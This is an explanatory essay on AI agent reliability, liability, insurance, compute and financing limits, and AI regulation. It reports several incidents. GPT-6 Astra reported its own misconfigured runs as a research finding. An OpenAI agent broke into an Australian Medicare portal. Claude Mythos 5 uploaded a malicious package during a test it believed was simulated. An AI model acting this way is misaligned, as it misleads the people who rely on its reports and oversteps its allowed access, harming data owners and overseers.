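The table assumes that one failed step ruins the task, that errors are independent, and that nobody corrects them. Real agents often do better because they correct some of their mistakes. An agent that goes wrong on 1 per cent of steps but corrects nine out of ten errors in time would finish about 90 per cent of its 100-step tasks.

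An AI agent's errors aren't independent across repeated attempts at the same task. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would therefore help only with the last group.

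### What the 2026 measurements found

Rabanser and his colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, such as finding facts online and working with files, and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but 24 contained errors.

| Quality | How the researchers tested it | What they found |
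|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Low in every model, with little improvement |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random | Most models coped well with faults and new formats, but rewording still changed the results of many |
| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was after each task | Newer models' confidence matched their success rates better, but on GAIA they were no better at telling their successes from their failures |
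| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules | The newest models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

An agent's confidence can be accurate on average and still be of little use. If an agent reports 80 per cent confidence on each of 100 tasks and gets 80 right, a supervisor still can't tell which 20 are wrong.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains in customer service and barely visible ones on GAIA. The small improvement may partly reflect how Rabanser and colleagues built the overall score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability and leaves safety out. Most models were already close to the maximum on two of the three robustness tests, so they had little room to improve. Getting the same result each time counts for only a ninth of the score. Taking similar steps each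 time counts for another ninth, though this matters to an auditor and not to a customer who wants a refund. The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each. Even so, every model had low consistency, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

METR's main measure shows how much the required success rate matters. It gives agents more than a hundred software tasks, runs each one six times and compares the results with how long human experts need. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it should succeed half the time. The 80 per cent horizon is the same thing for four successes in five. METR (2026) gives the general formula:

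horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is ten hours and β is 1, the model's 80 per cent horizon is two and a half hours, and its 99 per cent horizon is about six minutes.

The gap can be even wider. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, METR first estimated a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes. METR has since corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves behind these estimates. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the later 50 per cent figure as about 4.9 hours, with a wide range of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. It also considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has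 too few tasks hard enough for the latest models.

METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, which is rarely true of office work. Epoch AI's test of models on its own jobs is closer to office work. The October version gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would, and had one attempt with no human help.

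In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch graded AI models' work by hand on the points it would check in an employee's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65 per cent, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying, a mistake that a human checker who trusted the write-up would have missed.

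Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Demand for reliability tends to work this way because a model that meets 65 per cent of the requirements still needs someone to check everything, so a customer may save little until the model is reliable enough to do the whole task.

### Does reliability come free with capability?

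If better models become more reliable anyway, customers who want reliability have no reason to ask developers to stop pursuing general capability. METR's data support this view to some extent, because the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have followed similar trends. Rearranging its formula gives the chance of success on a task of fixed length t:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

With β at 1, a model with a two-hour horizon should complete 67 per cent of one-hour tasks, and one with a 16-hour horizon should complete 94 per cent. Reaching 99 per cent requires a horizon of 99 hours, and 99.9 per cent requires 999. Each tenfold cut in failures therefore requires a horizon roughly ten times as long. Progress has been fast enough to make that possible for short tasks, but people also give better models longer tasks, so the failure rate they see may hardly change.

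Results on paid freelance work support the same conclusion. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI produces work that a client would accept, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of projects to that standard when the index came out, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent. Part of the gain came from better supporting software for the newer models.

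Other evidence suggests that developers need to work on reliability separately from general capability. In Epoch's November test, Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65 per cent. The two are roughly level on Epoch's index of general capability, so capability as the index measures it doesn't explain the difference. Rabanser and his colleagues found that small models were often as consistent as large ones or more so, perhaps because large models can approach a task in more ways and don't always use the same one. They suspect that models' confidence became more accurate and their behaviour safer because developers trained for both.

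Work on reliability can also raise capability scores. When the data company Snorkel AI compared Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 on 26 hard coding tasks, success on the first try rose from 53 to 71 per cent as failures that ended a run midway almost disappeared (Sobel, 2026, *Fable 5.2 vs Fable 5.1*). The sample is small, and the gain amounts to about five tasks, but it shows why developers don't always have to choose between reliability and capability. An agent that stops crashing midway can finish longer jobs, and so looks more capable.

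Using a second model to check the first catches fewer errors than it would if the two failed independently, because models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. If each independently missed 1 per cent of errors, both would miss only one error in 10,000. The data company Toloka tested agents on tasks that involved following company policies. When models from two developers failed the same task, they shared at least one identical error 71 per cent of the time, compared with the 30 per cent Toloka would expect by chance.

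Reliability testing alone would divert fairly little money from work on generality. To be 95 per cent sure that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a developer needs about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure. Toloka puts Claude Fable 5 at $4.24 a task, so 3,000 attempts would cost about $13,000. Testing a thousand kinds of task this way would cost about $13 million for each new model, which is small compared with the cost of a frontier model.

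Delay costs a developer more now that cheaper models can catch up within weeks, as they did in September 2026. A developer that held a model back for two months to remove rare failures could lose the whole period in which it could charge extra. It might do better to release the model, let customers find the failures, and fix them in the next version. That works for drafting emails, where a person reads the result before sending it, but if an agent sometimes deletes databases, customers could lose data before the developer learns of the problem.

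### Software that comes with a proof

For some work, a more capable model can provide much stronger assurance than any amount of testing. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem published proofs that programs built from 123 open-source software libraries would not crash. Programmers usually look for crashes by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs. But even a 100-byte input has about 10²⁴¹ possible values, so fuzzing can never cover them all.

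The project turned existing fuzzing tests into precise mathematical statements, roughly of the form "no input below this size will make the program crash". Claude wrote a proof of each statement, and the proof checker Rocq checked it line by line. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, some of them undetected for years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

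Claude didn't have to be reliable for this to work, because the checker would reject any bad proofs. Writing ten bad proofs for every good one would only make the work take longer. Experts once needed 20 person-years to verify the core of a single operating system, seL4. Here greater capability made a very high standard of reliability practical, without needing a less general model.

The guarantee is narrow, though. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that it covers 239 ways of calling the libraries, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of processor and the Linux operating system. A program can also run without crashing and still give the wrong answer. Most of what agents do can't be proved correct this way, because nobody has a formal definition of things like a fair insurance settlement or a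 good research plan. A company can still use the method indirectly. For example, it can have a model write a program that calculates refunds, prove that the program follows the rules, and let the agent issue only the amounts the program calculates.

### Who pays when an agent causes harm

A company's choice of model depends on which costs it bears. Suppose one model costs 10 cents a task and fails 1 per cent of the time, while a more reliable one costs 20 cents and fails 0.1 per cent of the time. If each failure does $50 of damage, the first model costs an average of 60 cents a task including that damage, and the second costs 25. But if $45 of the damage falls on other people who never claim it back, the company's own costs are 15 cents and 20.5 cents, so it chooses the less reliable model. Liability law can reverse that choice by making the company pay the other $45.

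Under negligence, someone who fails to take reasonable care pays for the resulting harm. Under product liability, the maker or seller of a defective product pays for the injuries it causes. Under strict liability, the responsible party pays even if it was careful, and some proposals would apply this rule specifically to general AI systems.

The company that uses an AI agent is often the first to pay for its mistakes. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 812 Canadian dollars after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A company in that position could try to recover the money from the AI developer, but standard contracts typically limit the developer's liability to about what the company paid it over the previous year.

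Product liability could reach developers more directly. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to go ahead against Character.AI, whose chatbot a teenager had used before his suicide. The companies involved agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case never produced a final ruling on whether the chatbot was defective. A revised European Union directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim under it for injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but a business whose AI agent ruins a commercial database will have to rely on its contract.

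A 2026 incident shows how hard it can be to make an AI company pay for a serious failure. In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian portal for Medicare data, and the government did not learn of it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the incident completely unacceptable but said its direct effects were minor. The people whose data were at risk had no contract with OpenAI that would limit their claims. But courts mostly award damages for actual losses, and here those seem to have been small.

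In the other case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a security test. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation, but an error in the setup had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the company's models ignored evidence that their surroundings were real. A negligence claim would probably focus on the faulty setup, which a court can understand more easily than a model's judgement. The developer could respond by improving its test procedures, without changing how it trains its models.

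Regulators can act before anyone proves a loss. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair or deceptive business practices, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

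The FTC has punished unreliable AI at least once. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security, after the system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. A similar order against a frontier developer would be a strong incentive to make models more reliable. A milder outcome might have the opposite effect, because if the FTC only objects to misleading claims, a developer can comply by promising less.

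### What insurers can do

Most businesses would rather pay a premium than risk a large legal bill. An insurer can charge more for an AI agent that fails more often. If an agent handles a million refunds a year, fails on one in 1,000, and each failure costs $100, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. Cutting failures to one in 10,000 saves $90,000, and the insurer could pass some of that on to the company as a lower premium. But the insurer has to believe the failure rate, and few developers publish figures like those that Rabanser and his colleagues collected.

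Insurers can also exclude AI from their policies. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to do so. WR Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims over any actual or alleged use of AI, while AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion yet. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. If a shop's insurer adopts one, the shop may be uninsured for what its chatbot tells customers.

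Insurers worry most about losses that arrive together. They can cope with 10,000 unrelated accidents a year because the total is fairly predictable. If 10,000 companies use the same model and an update makes it misread contracts, all of them may claim in the same week. Toloka found that models from rival developers share errors, so spreading policies across several models would probably only partly reduce this risk.

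Some companies now sell AI cover that other insurers are withdrawing. Armilla, which works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy in 2025 that can pay out when a model's performance falls well below its level when the policy began, for example from 95 per cent correct answers to 85. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance with a safety standard and regular tests. The voice AI company ElevenLabs announced in February 2026 that it had obtained insurance for its agents after they passed tests involving thousands of simulated attacks.

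Requiring safeguards may be the most effective of these methods. Cyber insurers have pushed many companies to adopt extra login checks by refusing to cover them otherwise. Insurers could do something similar with AI agents. *AI agents are joyriding through production environments* (Wagner, 2026) reports a Palo Alto Networks survey, which found that businesses let agents change code and live systems but can't trace what the agents did or stop them quickly. Palo Alto Networks sells security products, so it has a reason to stress the problem. Still, an insurer could reasonably require a log and an off switch before covering an agent.

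The ElevenLabs policy is some evidence that insurance affects how companies test and deploy agents, but there seems to be no public case of an insurer or an exclusion changing how a developer trains a frontier model. Insurers also have limited leverage over the largest developers, which can face losses so large that they have to carry most of the risk themselves. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times the higher figure, to settle a single copyright case.

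The pressure therefore falls mainly on the businesses that use AI, and they can reduce their risk without buying a less general model. A bank can limit how much money an agent may move, require a person to approve large payments, and block the agent's access to customer records. It may well pay more for a reliable model too. But when tasks are hard, the most reliable model will often also be the most general, in which case the extra money will help pay for the next frontier model.

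## Could shortages of power, chips or money force a change?

A developer can use revenue from reliable models to build its next frontier model only if it can buy enough chips and electricity. A shortage would affect every developer, much as heat limited every maker of fast processors.

A frontier model needs tens or hundreds of thousands of AI chips, along with buildings, electricity and cooling, and the developer must pay for most of this before the model earns anything. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend about $650 billion that year, mostly on data centres and the equipment inside them. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's total, and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030. xAI's Colossus, the largest AI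 supercomputer that Epoch AI knew of in 2025, needed about 300 megawatts, while Meta's planned Hyperion site will need more than 1,500.

The price of electricity matters less than getting a grid connection. A one-gigawatt data centre running all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which cost about $530 million at $60 each. Industry estimates put the cost of building and equipping such a site at around $50 billion, or $10 billion a year if everything lasts five years. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the yearly cost by only about 5 per cent. Waiting two years for a connection is much worse, because the chips lose value as newer ones appear.

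### Training and inference compete for the same chips

Training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters it uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. Running the trained model (inference) takes roughly 2 × N operations per token, so inference has used more computation than training once the model has processed over three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For a model trained on 20 trillion tokens, that threshold is 60 trillion, about two days' traffic on the OpenRouter marketplace in November 2026. However, many models share that traffic, and much of it is cached text, which takes less computation to process.

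When chips for inference are scarce, developers can raise prices, ration use or switch customers to smaller models. In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had run out of GPUs and would have to release GPT-4.5 in stages. The same month, the Chinese developer DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments for its service because it was short of servers. Such shortages favour models that need less computing power, though these can still be general.

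A developer that lacks the chips to train a model ten times larger can instead let its existing model work ten times longer on each problem, or have it generate several answers and pick the best. This saves on training but uses more inference, so each answer costs more.

The same chips can train models and serve customers, so strong customer demand makes training more expensive. Suppose a chip earns $3 an hour from customers. A developer that uses 100,000 chips for a 90-day training run gives up about $650 million in sales. If customers bid the price up to $6, the run costs twice as much in lost sales, and the developer has a reason to postpone it. But customers' willingness to pay that much also shows how valuable a better model could be.

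### Do larger projects take too long?

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth in computing power was likely to slow soon. Investors don't know how much a far more powerful model would earn, so they prefer to pay for a moderate increase and see what the resulting model earns before deciding on the next increase. The time from planning a model to deploying it, which Epoch calls the lead time, also gets longer with each round, because the developer has to build things that it could once rent or buy.

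| Main task | Investment in computing | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

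Epoch's best guess is that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of computing equipment in 2025, and the total was growing about 2.2-fold each year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch expects longer lead times to delay this until about 2035.

The delay is so long because it accumulates. On a logarithmic scale, a 2.2-fold increase is about a third of a tenfold increase, so each 2.2-fold step takes about four months longer than the one before. If the first step takes a year, the second takes 16 months and the third 20. The dates below come from this simple calculation, starting in mid-2025, and the last is close to Epoch's.

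| Value of the developer's computing equipment | Date with steady growth | Date with longer lead times |
|---|---|---|
| $33 billion | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| $73 billion | mid-2027 | late 2027 |
| $160 billion | mid-2028 | mid-2029 |
| $350 billion | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| $1 trillion | late 2030 | late 2034 |

The dates are sensitive to the added lead time. In a closing caveat, Epoch gives eight months per tenfold increase instead of a year, and says four months is plausible. With four months, the same calculation reaches a trillion dollars in early 2032.

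It is too early to test the argument with data from 2026, because the two paths differ by less than 10 per cent at the end of that year. Epoch also expected developers to keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two, by giving training a larger share of their chips. The first clear test will come around 2028 or 2029, when the gap between the paths reaches a year.

Two developments already give reason to expect a smaller delay. AI revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected, so investors have had good news without waiting for the next round. xAI built Colossus in 122 days, while similar projects usually take one to two years. However, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) still expected growth in training compute to slow in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They also wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario that predicted very fast progress, so they don't generally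 tend to expect delays.

If Epoch is right, the result would be a slowdown. A developer that has to wait three years for its next large data centre will probably spend the time getting more general capability out of the chips it has.

### What happens if investors stop lending

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned in November that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, but no customer has yet paid for any AI. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a large buyer.

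Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that the biggest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. Their debts and other commitments, such as leases and guarantees, exceed $4 trillion. The Bank expects the industry to need even more financing in 2027. Developers have also made large commitments. In November 2025, Altman put OpenAI's at about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

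Higher interest rates alone would probably do little damage. Borrowing $10 billion for chips and repaying it over five years costs $2.3 billion a year at 5 per cent interest and $2.5 billion at 8 per cent. Nuclear plants were much more vulnerable because interest built up for a decade or more before they sold any electricity. The greater danger for AI developers is that lenders refuse to lend at all. The Bank of England thinks the commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue, and EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) notes that lower-rated borrowers linked to AI already pay a larger premium over safer ones.

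Suppose a developer has $50 billion a year in revenue. It spends $25 billion on running models for customers, $10 billion on staff and other costs, and $35 billion on research and training. Investors cover the $20 billion shortfall. If they stop, the developer has to cut $20 billion in spending. It won't want to cut what it spends on running models for customers, because every dollar spent there brings in two. If it cuts only research and training, that budget falls from $35 billion to $15 billion, while paying customers may notice nothing for months.

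In a long credit squeeze, a developer would probably keep the research that pays off soonest, such as making models cheaper to run. Similarly, airlines that were short of money in 2002 preferred a fuel-efficient Boeing design to the company's faster Sonic Cruiser. Such a squeeze is therefore one of the more plausible ways scarcity could redirect AI research, at least towards cheaper models.

Two things would weaken the effect of a crash. Google, Microsoft and Meta have large profits from other businesses and could keep training models when their rivals could not. Many computing contracts also run for years, so a developer might have to pay for chips even if customers didn't want them, and training a new model on those idle chips would cost little extra. A crash could also help the survivors, who could buy data centres cheaply from bankrupt companies, as some buyers did with optical fibre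 after the dot-com bust.

### Local opposition to data centres

On 14 July 2026 New York became the first American state to impose a statewide moratorium on large data centres, when Governor Kathy Hochul temporarily halted new ones that need more than 50 megawatts. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) reports that data centres and other projects seeking grid connections in the state needed more than 12 gigawatts in total. Maine's legislature had already approved an 18-month pause on sites above 20 megawatts, but the governor vetoed it after lawmakers refused to exempt a project in the town of Jay.

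Most restrictions on data centres are local. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found in August that most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (Ortiz, 2026) counted at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums or bans that Californian authorities had passed or proposed since June. Voters have been even more hostile. By 13 November they had decided 47 ballot measures on data centres, and 46 of the results limited development (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). In Clarksville, Arkansas, 425 signatures were enough to force a vote on up to $50 billion of bonds for a single project.

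Some places have acted before anyone proposed a data centre. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes a moratorium through 2031 in Independence County, Arkansas, prompted by officials' worries about the water supply. Texas, usually friendlier to the industry, paused grid connections while it audited data centre projects.

It is hard to say how much computing the industry has lost. *Hochul's Data Center Moratorium Lands as $130 Billion in Projects Stalled Nationwide* (Zafar, 2026) reports that $130 billion in projects stalled in a single quarter, while news reports in September put the value of disrupted projects at $68 billion. Even the higher figure is only a fifth of what the four largest companies planned to spend in 2026. The comparison is rough, since a project's cost covers several years and many stalled projects will later restart or move.

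A data centre is easier to move than a nuclear plant was, because the plant had to be near the people who used its electricity. A developer can train a model in one country and sell it in another. It can also build smaller sites. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, a site just under New York's limit could run about 33,000 Nvidia H100s. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, which are older and slower. Small, scattered sites suit inference better than the largest training runs, because separate sites can answer separate customers, while the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly.

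Local opposition could therefore slow frontier training more than everyday use of AI. It would have to spread to many states and other countries before developers ran out of places to build.

### Did chip shortages make Chinese AI less general?

Export controls are the closest thing to an experiment on chip scarcity. In October 2022 the United States banned the sale of its best AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market that calculated about as fast as the original but exchanged data with other chips at less than half the speed. The government banned the H800 too a year after the first ban, and has since tightened and loosened the rules several times.

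DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 after training it on 2,048 H800 chips. The final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $5.6 million. That figure excludes staff, earlier experiments and the cost of buying the chips. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, took about 31 million chip-hours on H100s. V3 matched or beat it on most of the tests DeepSeek reported, with about an eleventh of the chip time.

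Much of the saving came from a design called a mixture of experts, which divides a model into many parts and uses only a few at a time. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion of its own. DeepSeek also stored many numbers in 8 bits instead of the usual 16. To cope with the H800's slow connections, it reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data between chips.

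That last technique is good evidence of induced innovation, since a company with unrestricted chips would have had less reason to invent it. The rest is harder to attribute to export controls. Researchers at Google had used mixtures of experts years before the controls. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in January 2025 that V3's cost was roughly in line with the usual yearly fall in the cost of AI. Amodei had an interest in this argument, since he supported export controls and ran a rival company, but it is supported by the much cheaper models that American developers were also releasing at the time.

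Better training data may also explain part of the saving. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed to reach a given result by a factor of 12, while better model designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. The experiments were tiny by frontier standards and did not involve Chinese developers' private data, but anyone could have used the public improvements, however many chips they had. American developers accuse Chinese companies of distilling their models. If that is true, some of the efficiency depended on the American developers' expensive training runs.

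The shortage was also incomplete. DeepSeek's parent company, a hedge fund, had bought about 10,000 A100s before the controls began, and smugglers have brought others into China. Nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have built with unlimited chips.

Their work still aimed at general capability, though its cause is less clear. V3 handled only text, while OpenAI's GPT-4o also took images and sound, but V3 could write programs, solve mathematics problems and answer questions on almost any subject. The Chinese models that took so much work from American ones in 2026 were general too. Chinese developers responded to scarcity by looking for ways to reach general capability with fewer resources, and the methods they published helped developers elsewhere do the same.

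### Progress in 2026

If shortages were already holding back the frontier, progress should have slowed. One measure of progress is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token in unseen text, measured before further training such as reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good answers). *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example of a model that has read "I really like" and has to predict "chocolate". The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a probability of 50 per cent gives a loss of 0.69 and 60 per cent gives 0.51. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over all the tokens.

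In November 2026 OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models, measured on its own code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), hoped that developers could use it as a shared measure of progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. The typical probability a model gives to the right token rises by about 2 per cent a year at the first rate and about 17 per cent a year at the second.

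The change may not last. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once, using chips it had been unable to use well. If so, the loss will fall more slowly once the company has used up its spare computing power. The test set is also small, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, mentions but doubts the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact.

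If a shortage made large pretraining runs impossible, developers might well find another route to general capability, as OpenAI did when improvements from pretraining stalled. The same blog points out that pretraining loss barely differed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, yet GPT-5.2 was far more capable. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively.

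A severe enough chip shortage would also affect reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, since both need chips. In a study of acceleration, Epoch AI found none on one of its four measures, WeirdML V2, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on such restricted conditions. Some recent progress may therefore depend on letting models use plenty of computing, which would not be possible if inference became scarce.

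So far, though, people who expected slower progress have mostly been wrong. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
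| METR's 80 per cent time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Todd says his early forecasts were too low partly because he gave too much weight to the chance that progress would return to its slower pre-2024 rate.

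Not all forecasts were too cautious. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in July 2026 that AI had progressed at about 75 per cent of the pace described in *AI 2027*. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of the year may also prove too high. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic growth.

These forecasts covered test scores and revenue, so they offer little evidence about what would happen if the supply of computing grew more slowly. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, estimates that AI has already roughly doubled the speed of AI research without a chip shortage getting in the way, but still thinks chips could become a bottleneck later. If they did, developers would have to choose which experiments to drop, and they would not necessarily drop those aimed at general capability first.

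## Could the law favour narrow AI over general AI?

When chips or money run short, each developer decides which research to drop. A law could influence that decision by making general systems more expensive to build or sell than narrow ones. Few existing laws try to do this. Most base their requirements on something other than generality, such as how customers use a system or how much computing went into training it. A developer that wants a lighter burden will change whatever the requirements are based on, if it can do so cheaply.

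| What triggers the rule | Example | Easiest way to reduce the burden | Effect on generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The use | EU rules on AI for hiring and lending | Refuse to sell for that use | Small |
| Training compute | EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations | Train a smaller model | The model is weaker but still general |
| The developer's size | $500 million in yearly revenue, in California and New York | None for a large company | None |
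| A dangerous skill | US government tests of hacking ability | Remove the skill | A gap in one area |
| Generality combined with autonomy | Anthony Aguirre's proposal, *Keep the Future Human* | Build a system that lacks one of them | Potentially large |

### Rules about particular uses

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including screening job applicants and judging whether people can repay loans. A company that sells a system for one of these uses will have to test it, keep records and make sure people can oversee it.

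Such rules can put a narrow product at a disadvantage. Suppose compliance costs €1 million. A company whose model only screens job applicants has to recover the whole sum from its customers, which is €10,000 each if it has 100. The developer of a general model can forbid applicant screening in its terms and keep selling the model for other uses.

But the same rules give employers a reason to buy the narrow product. An employer that adapts a general model to screen applicants may take on the seller's duties. Few employers could do the required testing, so many would probably prefer a product whose maker had already done it.

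Nobody will know for some time which effect is stronger. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until those rules apply, the Act regulates general models more strictly than their use in hiring or lending.

### The EU's compute thresholds

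The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) usually count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that does only a few tasks well is exempt even if it passes that threshold. The Commission's examples include models trained with 10²⁴ operations to transcribe speech, play chess or predict the weather.

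The exemption rewards narrow AI, but the duties it removes are fairly light. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Companies that adapt someone else's model are usually exempt too, as the duties apply to them only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original.

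The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", meaning that it could do large-scale harm across the EU. Its developer must also test for such risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists these risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the 10²⁵ threshold, which can be before training starts.

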